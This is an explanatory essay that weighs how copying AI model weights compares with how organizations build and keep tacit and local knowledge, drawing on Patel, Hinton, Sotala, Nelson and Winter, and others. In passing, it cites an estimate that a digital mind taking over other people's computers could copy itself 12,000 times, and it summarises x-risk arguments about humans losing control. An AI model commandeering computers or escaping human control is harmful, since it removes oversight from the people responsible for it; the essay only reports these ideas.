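# Copying expertise at once versus learning on the job: AI models and the knowledge of organizations

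## What is copied when a model is copied, and what an organization knows

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run one copy or a hundred thousand, given enough hardware, and every copy starts with the same abilities. The expertise of a company, laboratory or ministry consists of what its staff know, its files and manuals, and its habits of working together, and each new member takes months or years to learn it. When experienced people leave, some of it goes with them. But people keep learning from their work, while the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude learn little from theirs after release.

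Which of these differences counts for more matters to an older dispute, about how new a thing advanced AI would be.

### Corporations as a precedent

Some people who doubt that AI poses an unusual danger point out that humanity already lives with agents more capable than any single person. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles describes this argument in order to answer it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any cognitive work a person can.) The argument is that corporations reason about the world in general, outperform individuals at a range of cognitive tasks, and pursue goals such as profit that differ from those of humanity at large. Katja Grace sharpened it in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by replacing "AI" with "corporation" in the standard case for an AI catastrophe. That case holds that goal-directed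 systems will have goals that conflict with human ones, and that humans will lose control of the future as a result. Most of the steps still hold for corporations, but few people think corporations will end the human species, so the standard case seems to prove too much. A possible reply is that corporations consist of humans who restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. Grace answers that anyone making the standard case then has to state that difference and base the case on it. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* extends her point to states, since the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any firm.

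Corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, closest to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*. As Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because many people can divide the work. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would have played about as well as its strongest player and lost to the world champion. Hiring more staff also doesn't make anyone think faster. Arbital adds that an advanced AI, unlike a corporation, could run a growing number of perfectly coordinated copies of itself as computing power increases.

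In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his picture of the future economy on that last difference. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. Google cannot hire a second Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated engineers, but a firm that had an AI of his ability could run a million copies of it, all with the same judgment and unspoken know-how. Patel gives his own essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work, and he assumes AI systems that can already do basically anything a human can. That assumption matters a great deal here, because learning a job is one of the things humans can do.

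The strength of the reply to the precedent argument therefore depends on how much useful expertise is copied with a model. Grace herself gives a reason to ask how much that is. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Bob has far more at his command than Alice, and hardly any of it comes from his own intelligence, because he inherits what other people found out. AI systems can get much of the same inheritance by reading the internet. But people also acquire it by imitating habits, learning directly from one another, and using things such as factories, which embody work that even their owners may not have in explicit form. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will extract all this more easily than people do.

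### What the weights hold

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random. During the main phase of a language model's training, the network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. The training program measures how far the prediction was from the actual fragment and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts, programming and much else, spread across the network so that no one can look up a particular item in a particular place. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, and release it.

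From then on the weights normally stay fixed. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that when a user tells a model it did a good job, the praise has no effect on the weights. One reason developers keep the weights fixed is that hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be abusive. Another is that enough updates, even from well-meaning users, would damage what the model had already learned, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also pointed out that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that has kept changing.

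What does vary in ordinary use is the context, meaning the text that the model has in front of it while it works. With θ for the weights and c for the context, the model computes

p(next fragment | c, θ),

the probability of each possible next fragment given both. A user who pastes in a manual has changed c, and the answers may improve a great deal. Researchers call such improvement in-context learning, and Transformer dates its first demonstration to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Nothing has happened to θ. When the session ends, c normally goes, and the next session begins from the same θ and an empty page. A thousand other copies at work in the same minute share θ, and each has its own c, so a lesson that arises in one of them has no path to the rest.

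Products that seem to remember their users rely on a memory system, which is software that stores notes in a separate database and later puts them back into the context. The context is limited but can be large. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, could take in roughly two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels according to Transformer.

Copying a model means duplicating θ. An operator can also duplicate c by saving the text and giving it to every other copy, and the lesson then spreads as fast as the file can be copied. But this works only if the text contains the lesson and a person or program decides to save it.

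### Where an organization keeps its knowledge

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) define an individual's skill as the ability to carry out a smooth sequence of coordinated behaviour that ordinarily works in its usual setting. Their examples range from serving a tennis ball to judging which job candidate to hire. People who have such a skill can seldom explain it fully. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started his theory of knowledge from this observation, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a wrong idea, and still cycle happily. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

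Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully describe because the pupil's own intelligent effort bridges the gap between the instruction and the performance. Through that effort, the pupil discovers what the teacher could not say. On this account, tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses in practice but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Nelson and Winter treat tacitness as a matter of degree, since words convey algebra better than carpentry, and carpentry better than gymnastics. They also mention emergencies in which radio instructions enabled someone who was not a pilot to land a small plane. When enough depends on it, people manage to articulate a good deal that they had never needed to say. The sociologist Harry Collins later classified tacit knowledge by why it stays unsaid.

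Local knowledge is different, though the two often occur together. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) described "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing of an idle machine, a surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption, or a half-empty cargo ship. Most of this knowledge could be stated in a sentence. A central authority has trouble using it because it is scattered among many people, goes out of date, and is lost in statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, and his point about statistics applies only partly to software that could read a firm's every message, because messages contain far more detail than totals. He also remarked, in a point that carries over better, that people still have a great deal to learn in any occupation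 after their theoretical training, and that they spend a big part of their working lives learning particular jobs.

Some of an organization's knowledge also lies in how its members work together. Nelson and Winter call an organization's repeated patterns of activity its routines, and they hold that routines are the main store of its working knowledge; in their phrase, "organizations remember by doing". Written records help but are not enough. To know a job, a member needs the right skills and must also know which signal calls for which skill. For example, a member who can tell the time must also know what to do at about ten o'clock on the last working day of the month. Even instructions in plain English are full of names for local products, customers and places, and words like "promptly" and "too hot" have local meanings that a newcomer does not know. The theory fits organizations that produce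 visibly the same thing for years, such as a tool factory or a primary school, and Nelson and Winter concede that it fits research laboratories and consulting firms less neatly.

Routines can outlast the people who perform them. *Organizational Learning*, a research review by Levitt and March (1988), found that the lessons of experience are kept in rule books, accounts, stories, the way relationships are arranged, and a shared sense of how things are done. Much experience goes unrecorded because recording it costs too much. Organizations lose what they have learned when many newcomers arrive at once, or when those who should teach them lack the time.

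There is some quantitative evidence that organizations learn more than their individual workers do. Studies of aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of the nth airframe followed

Cₙ = C₁ · n⁻ᵃ,

where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe and a is a constant that sets how fast costs fall. With a at 0.32, for example, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about a fifth. Most later studies, as Levitt and March report, attribute more of the decline to the producer's cumulative output than to the growing experience of individual workers. Estimates of the learning rate vary substantially between industries and products, so the curve shows that such learning exists and says little about how much to expect in a given office.

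### A support engineer and a new copy

Suppose a support engineer has worked for five years at a firm that sells payroll software to hospitals. On the last working day of the month, a hospital writes that its export is "stuck again". The manual recommends restarting the server. The engineer knows that when this customer writes "stuck", the file has usually arrived and is waiting for a clerk's approval. She also knows that a restart today would interrupt the pay runs of four other hospitals. If there is a real fault, she will call a particular colleague in the database team, because the official queue takes two days.

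A copy of a language model, started that morning and given the same message, can list the likely causes of a stalled export more completely than most new hires can. It may well then recommend the restart.

| What the job draws on | The engineer after five years | The new copy | What copying the model transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill: reading error logs, querying a database, explaining a fix | Strong in the areas she has worked in | Broad, and the same in every copy | All of it, in the weights |
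| Written local facts: manuals, past tickets, customers' settings | Remembers many, knows where to find the rest | None, except what was public before training, until someone gives it the files | Little or nothing through the weights; the files can go to every copy separately |
| Unwritten local practice: what "stuck" means, whom to ring, what not to touch on payday | Picked up by working there | None | Nothing |

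The last row includes both knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down and knowledge that may be hard to put into words. Anyone could record the colleague's name in ten seconds. The engineer may also sense from the look of a log that a fault will come back next month, and she might not be able to explain why. Better record-keeping would capture more facts like the name, but most of the knowledge behind such hunches would remain unrecorded.

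Tacit knowledge can be copied if it is in a model's weights. A model's general skill is about as tacit as knowledge gets, since nobody can read off from the weights how it finds a bug, yet copying the file transfers the skill perfectly. Nelson and Winter noticed that a complex machine may also embody what amounts to tacit knowledge, because it does its job and nobody can explain how. What the engineer learned in five years would copy as easily as grammar does if it could be put into the weights, but getting it there is the difficulty.

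The differences grow over time, some in the engineer's favor and some in the copy's. After the ticket is closed, the engineer keeps what she learned and may mention it to colleagues at lunch, but what the copy worked out disappears with its context unless a memory system saved it. If the firm wins fifty new hospitals, it can have twenty more copies at full general skill the same afternoon, while twenty new hires would need years to reach her level. If she resigns, the firm loses much of what is in the bottom row of the table.

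### Four positions

People who have thought about this disagree about which row matters most and how long the gaps in the right-hand column will last. Patel takes two of the positions without contradicting himself, because his essay on firms assumes that AGI has arrived, while his complaint about learning concerns today's models.

- Copying outdoes anything that institutions can manage, because a firm that can duplicate its best workers and teams, unspoken skill included, escapes the slow teaching that holds back every human organization; this is the view in Patel's essay on automated firms.
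- Copies must learn on the job before they can compete with experienced people, and the lack of such learning is a major bottleneck that the next few years will not remove, as Patel argued in a separate post that Transformer describes.
- Notes, long contexts and regular retraining will do, since larger systems with these aids will come to look just like human learners, as the researcher Nathan Lambert expects, or will transform the economy even if they never do, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds (both quoted by Transformer).
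- Much of what an organization knows resists copying altogether, because it exists in shared practice and passing circumstances that no record captures in full, a view that draws on Polanyi, Hayek, and Nelson and Winter.

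## The case that copying outdoes institutional knowledge transfer

The argument for copying is older than large language models. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, considered any mind that runs on a computer, including an upload, a hypothetical software replica of a particular person's brain. He pointed out that after nine months of pregnancy, a child usually needs two to three decades before it can do productive work, and that raising one in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, on the estimate he used. Copying a digital mind is very quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs the copy. Bostrom also listed ease of duplication among the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), and he noted that a newborn child remembers nothing of what its parents learned. He imagined copies that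 synchronize their memories at intervals, so that each soon knows what the others have learned.

As Sotala reports, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 and 2008 that if minds could be copied, the mind willing to work for the lowest wage would multiply until nobody wanted another worker of that type. Wages would fall to the cost of maintaining the hardware. The copies would control a great deal of wealth as a group, though each would be poor. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of such emulated people, or "ems", in which an employer can train one em and then copy it, or copy a whole team whose members already work well together.

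Sotala also used copying to argue against treating corporations as a precedent for AGI. The researcher Bach had argued in 2010 that companies, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would add to the power of organizations without changing anything fundamental. Sotala replied that organizations cannot copy their members or pass a mastered skill to everyone at once, that they become less efficient as they grow, and that small interest groups inside them can take over their goals.

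### Sharing weights and teaching in words

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) attributes the difference to hardware. What a brain has learned is lost when the brain dies. A younger brain can acquire that knowledge only by learning to mimic what the older one produces, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". Digital machines are interchangeable, so thousands of them can run exactly the same model. Each copy computes changes to its weights from different data, and then all the copies adopt the average of those changes. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

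Hinton's rough estimates for the two channels vary from talk to talk. Notes on his talks by Stellar Moments and in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* put a sentence at about 100 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). For digital agents that share weights, Stellar Moments gives a billion bits, ten million times as much, and TeamDay gives trillions. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. The figure for language seems about right, since a blog post, *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits per second, so 100 bits take two or three seconds to say. At that speed, a billion bits would take six to ten months of nonstop talking, and a trillion would take more than five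 hundred years.

But these numbers measure channel capacity, which is a poor guide to how much anyone learns. At the payroll firm, a colleague could tell a new hire in one sentence that "stuck" means the file is waiting for a clerk's approval. That sentence is enough because the hire already knows English, payroll and what a clerk is. Changing a trillion weights might teach a model no more than that. So the ratio of ten million exaggerates copying's advantage for anything people can state. It probably understates the advantage for skills that nobody can state, since a sentence conveys almost none of the skill.

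Hinton has also compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know something as soon as one of them learns it. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a critical essay in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, objects that this gives the public a false picture of current systems, whose weights stay fixed while in use. If copies did update their weights as they worked, experience on one server might raise a particular weight while experience on another lowered it. The objection is correct about today's products, but it doesn't refute Hinton's account of training, where developers do combine the updates of many copies.

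### Skills that nobody has to explain

The strongest part of the case is that copying transfers a skill without anyone having to explain or demonstrate it, or even know that it exists. A teacher can pass on only what she can put into words or demonstrate, and the pupil has to rediscover the rest. Copying a model's weights reproduces every number, whether the numbers encode the capital of France or a sense of which bug reports are serious.

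Losses in teaching also accumulate. If, for illustration, each generation of staff passes on 90% of its unspoken practice, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the original remains after five handovers. A fifth-generation copy of a file is identical to the first. Human successors also add discoveries of their own, so a firm may know more after five generations than it did at the start, but it will have steadily lost older knowledge that copying would have kept.

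A good teacher can pass one skill to a pupil with quite different strengths, but an operator who wants one model's debugging skill usually has to copy the whole model. Sotala thought that digital minds might trade self-contained skill modules if skills were separable. In current networks they mostly aren't, because each ability is spread across the weights along with everything else.

### Patel's automated firm

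*What fully automated firms will look like* applies these ideas to a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. Patel thinks most people who expect human-level AI focus too much on how clever each system will be and too little on what many systems can do together because they are digital. His argument has five steps. He is 25% confident in it, so the details are best read as a worked-out possibility.

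A firm could begin by copying not only individual workers but also successful teams, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once. This would partly answer Nelson and Winter, who located much of an organization's knowledge in how its members work together. If every member of a team is software, a copy of the team would include its habits of cooperation, provided the operator also saved any notes and contexts the members had built up about each other. Patel expects management to change even more than labour. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. The copies would share the same goals, so the firm would no longer have to worry about managers who pursue their own interests.

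The next step in the argument is merging what the copies learn. Pichai now learns about Google from filtered reports and meetings, but a central "mega-Sundar" could absorb everything its copies had seen, through written summaries, the models' internal representations or direct edits to the weights. On this account, the firm would preserve and share all the tacit knowledge of millions of copies. Merging assumes much more than copying, which needs only a file, because each copy must have learned something lasting from its work. Patel himself mentions a reason for even machines to keep some communication in discrete symbols: having to compress an experience into a message can turn it into a usable insight.

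The third step, scaling, changes which jobs are expensive. Once a firm has one AI engineer as good as Jeff Dean, it pays only for the computing power to run another. The expensive jobs are then those where extra thinking is worth the money. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running its AI chief executive, which could simulate several years of market developments before deciding whether to buy a competitor.

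In his fourth step, distillation means producing smaller, specialized versions of the central model. He expects these to differ more in skills than in facts. Facts take up little room in a network, so there is little reason to remove particle physics from an AI plumber, while complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to need many more weights.

The last step in Patel's argument concerns evolution and relies on Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Branwen observes that large differences in efficiency persist between companies for years, yet the best companies do not multiply and take over every industry. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and markets select among them through bankruptcy, but companies cannot replicate. A bacterium divides into nearly identical cells, while a large company's new division may be nothing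 like its parent and have none of what made the parent successful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues similarly in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that much of a company's character comes from a few key officers, and that chief executives cannot duplicate themselves.

Branwen's statement that corporations don't evolve is too strong for fast-food chains, which open thousands of near-identical restaurants. But their work is unusually easy to write down in a manual, so the exception fits his explanation fairly well. He contrasts corporations with software such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because every copy plays as well as the original and developers can keep improving it. The same would apply to a company made entirely of software, and a successful one could start a hundred others that shared its methods from the first day.

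Easier internal coordination would allow firms to grow much larger, but Patel doesn't conclude that one firm would take over the economy. A firm that plans everything internally can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses remain the outside check. He also thinks the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders would get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know as little as they do now.

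### What a copy costs

The economic argument rests on spreading one training bill over many workers. Let C be the cost of training a model, N the number of copies at work, r the cost of running one copy for a year, and T the number of years. Each copy then costs

C/N + rT.

A human employee costs h + wT, where h is the cost of training that person and w is the yearly salary. The employer pays h again for every new hire. Copying is cheaper when

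N > C / (h + T(w − r)),

as long as the lower part of the fraction is positive. If it is zero or negative, copying never becomes cheaper, however many copies there are.

Suppose C is $1 billion, h is $200,000, w is $150,000 and T is five years. A demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a rough estimate of r. Nine Claude agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) worked on a research problem for a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, or $45,000 for a working year of 2,000 hours. At that rate, a copy costs $225,000 to run for five years, plus its share of the training cost.

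| Copies at work (N) | Cost per copy over five years | Cost per human employee over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,225,000 | $950,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,225,000 | $950,000 |
| 1,380 | about $950,000 | $950,000 |
| 10,000 | $325,000 | $950,000 |
| 100,000 | $235,000 | $950,000 |

*Illustrative figures, except for the hourly running cost.*

The threshold is about 1,380 copies. If running a copy cost as much as a salary, only the training costs would differ, and the threshold would be C/h, or 5,000 copies. If running each copy cost $200,000 a year, the human would be cheaper no matter how many copies were made.

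N, the number of copies that share a training cost, depends on how widely the knowledge is useful. A developer can spread the cost of general skill over every customer in the world, so even a small business with ten copies benefits. Knowledge of one payroll firm's customers is useful only at that firm. If further training in that knowledge cost $2 million and the firm ran twenty copies, each copy's share would be $100,000, half of what it cost to train a person in the example above. With five copies, each share would be $400,000, and hiring people would be cheaper.

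All these figures assume that one copy does the work of one employee. If staff instead had to spend $100,000 a year correcting each copy, because it did not retain what they told it, the threshold in the first example would rise from about 1,380 copies to about 4,400. At $145,000 a year, no number of copies would be enough. The conclusion is therefore quite sensitive to how well copies learn, which the formula does not include.

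### How many copies run now

AI laboratories already run many copies of their models at once. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures that Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That number leaves out copies that serve customers, and the agents may run on more than one version of Claude. In 2012, Sotala estimated, on what he considered fairly conservative assumptions, that a digital mind able to take over other people's computers could make 12,000 copies of itself. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents shared a training bill of $1 billion, each one's share would be about $33,000.

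These copies have not replaced the organization around them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work without people in any area that Anthropic measured. The nine agents in the April demonstration shared their findings through a forum, which is closer to Hinton's slow channel than to the averaging of weights. They still closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. But 800 agent-hours is roughly ten times what two people work in a week, so some of the agents' advantage came from the extra hours.

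### Three limits on copying

Anyone can store a million copies of a model cheaply, but the copies can't do any work without hardware to run them. Patel accepts this and names computing power as the factor that will limit his automated firms. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for model output already appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. OpenAI, writing about the automation of its own research, also describes computing power as a constraint, which may become more important as others ease. It adds that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. More copies would then help only with the work that copies can do. Investment can ease a hardware shortage, though, and the shortage raises r in the cost formula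 without affecting the claim that copying preserves skill.

Identical copies also have the same faults. Suppose a worker misjudges one case in ten. If three workers make their mistakes independently and the firm follows the majority, the error rate falls to 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³, or 2.8%. Three copies of one model that fail on the same cases would still be wrong 10% of the time. In practice, copies see different contexts and their answers are partly random, so the true figure would probably lie in between. Patel's firm is particularly exposed because an error of judgment in the AI chief executive would recur in every product and every negotiation. Human organizations are partly protected because their members disagree. But once developers correct a fault in a model, they can replace every copy, whereas a company whose staff have a bad habit has to retrain them one at a time.

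Sotala noted that copies of a mind may work together smoothly if they care about a common goal, but copies of a selfish mind might cooperate no better than people do. He thought falling wages could then make copying a disadvantage for an upload that makes many copies of itself.

The most serious limit is that a copy starts with only what its original learned. Hanson's ems largely avoid this problem because the original is a person who has already done the job. If someone could copy the payroll engineer after five years at the firm, two people would know what "stuck" meant. The original of a language model is the model that came out of training, which has never worked at the firm. The argument from ems to language models therefore holds for general skill but not for the engineer's local practice.

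Patel's essay avoids this limit by assuming AI systems that can already learn a job as people do. But he expects some knowledge to stay scarce, and argues that when labour is easy to copy, a firm's protection against competitors will be the data and know-how specific to its industry. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or clone equally skilled people, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it.

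## The case that copies must learn on the job to compete

Patel doesn't think current models meet the assumption behind his automated firm. In a June essay on when AGI might arrive, Patel (2025) argued that big companies have been slow to rebuild their work around language models because the models do not get better at a job by doing it.

His evidence came from his own podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him one passage at a time. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, self-contained, text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model well.

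A new human editor might also start at five out of ten. But Patel's editors became extremely good by noticing many small things about what the audience liked and what excited him. With a model, he could only keep rewording the instructions, which improved the results far less. He concludes that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

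He compares the problem to teaching a child the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed notes for the next one, who must play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. The analogy slightly understates what language models can do, since a new copy already has strong general skills and a trained musician can do a lot with written advice. It fits better for the parts of a job that nobody can put into words.

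Patel did see models learn within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay and told the model what was wrong with its versions, it made good suggestions. The model lost that grasp of his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compresses long sessions into summaries, but he found that it often undid improvements they had worked out together because the summary left out the reasons for them. He therefore estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even if progress stopped, companies should be able to automate white-collar jobs within five years, because the work is valuable and data on it are easy to collect.

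The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay that the difference between how models and people learn is one of degree. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Greenblatt thinks people learn their jobs similarly, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. He also guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this an easy product feature. If he is right, Patel's trials show what a customer could do with mid-2025 products, which newer models have since replaced, but are weaker evidence of what training could achieve.

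### What the laboratories pay for

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from how AI laboratories spend their money. They pay other companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People do not practice with every program they might need before starting work. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies then paid specialists to have their reasoning written out as code, and laboratories now spend billions of dollars on specialists' worked examples.

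One answer is that the laboratories only need to build an automated AI researcher, and a million copies of it could then work out how to make models learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Automating AI research also doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

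A better answer is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but the point weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Laboratories would have reason to teach common skills in advance even if their models learned as well as people do, just as medical schools train students who are already good learners. Spending on such training therefore suggests that laboratories don't expect cheap learning on the job very soon, but it is poor evidence about the next ten years.

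Patel's point about skills that only one workplace needs still holds. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but the training would have to fit the way the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides, and her next small task would need another training project. No other laboratory would share the cost. A person learns such things from a few corrections by a colleague.

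Patel adds that every working day contains a hundred tasks of this kind, and that no predefined set of skills could automate even one job. The second claim is too strong, since six months later he gave bank tellers and travel agents as examples of work predictable enough for older software to take over.

### Two hundred million words

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel made it central to his argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. This assumes about 16 waking hours a day for 18 years. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million times as much.

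| Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million words |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 50,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

A million is therefore the upper end of his range. English text also has about four tokens for every three words, which lowers each multiple by a quarter. Neither correction changes the conclusion much.

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps laboratories could close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel notes that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest models have roughly five trillion weights. His reply relies on a formula from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study by DeepMind researchers of how models improve with size and data:

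L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

L is the model's error in predicting text, P its number of weights, and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that nothing can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term but leave the last one, which only more data can reduce.

The saving in data follows from this. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, A/Pᵅ equals β/α times B/Dᵝ. With an infinitely large model, the developer can cut the data until the last term alone is as large as both terms were before. The amount of data then falls by a factor of

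(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of ten. Dividing a gap of 50,000 to 1,000,000 by 8.5 would leave roughly 6,000 to 120,000.

Patel says that other constants would not change the nature of this result. The saving would always be finite, but its size depends heavily on β. If α and β were both 0.1, the factor would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. The calculation is good evidence that enlarging current models won't give them human sample efficiency, but it doesn't cover different training methods.

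### Whether the comparison is fair

Patel thinks evolution produced a good way to learn, and that the learning itself happens within each lifetime. One objection is that much of the learning may have happened through evolution, before a person is born. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to specify the strengths of the brain's connections. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, it holds less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his argument.)

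But a small genome can still save an animal a lot of learning. In *AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave Patel the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested a way to separate the two explanations when he spoke to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Our ancestors needed vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may explain why people are so good at them. It probably can't explain why people learn mathematics and programming well, since these are recent. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

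Patel's other answer is more relevant to jobs. Even if training on trillions of tokens only makes up for what evolution gave humans, a model with that training still needs examples from hundreds of experts to learn each new skill. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

The word count also leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this sensory data comes to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a person takes in 10 to 100 billion tokens and a model trains on 10 to 100 trillion, the gap falls to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. Patel argues that the extra data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. Their example shows that no single sense is necessary, but they still take in data through their other senses.

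Driving raises the same difficulty. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and, even counting 16 years of earlier experience, uses a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. In a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant agreed that comparing a teenager's driving practice with Waymo's training data is unfair, but maintained that brains can do things no existing algorithm can, even with equal data.

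The strongest objection to Patel's argument concerns in-context learning. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a reader argued that human learning should be compared with in-context learning. Models can work from a few examples or even one, and the reader said they easily pick up new programming languages this way. This claim directly contradicts the example of the hundred professors.

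A calculation that Patel put to Karpathy supports the same conclusion. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per token. For each token in its context, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares information in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and information in the context to working memory. The figures measure storage, not understanding, but they help explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its context.

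So models can learn from few examples, and the million-fold figure understates their ability to do so. But the objection does not refute Patel's 2025 complaint that what models learn this way does not last.

Patel has also conceded that poor sample efficiency often doesn't matter commercially. A developer can be extremely wasteful in training a model for common office tasks because billions of later sessions share the cost, and he takes the laboratories' revenue growth as a sign that such training is very valuable. Work that keeps producing problems far from anything in the training data remains difficult. Patel counts software engineering as such work and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

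### What would follow if copies could learn

Patel's doubts concern only the next few years. Once models can learn on the job, he expects their value to jump, because copies could combine what they learned. One copy might work as an accountant and another as a video editor, and the model they share would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks it might soon become superintelligent in practice, even if its algorithms didn't improve. In December 2025 he expected the change to come in stages, as one laboratory released a weak version and others imitated it. He also thought each additional copy would probably contribute less than the one before.

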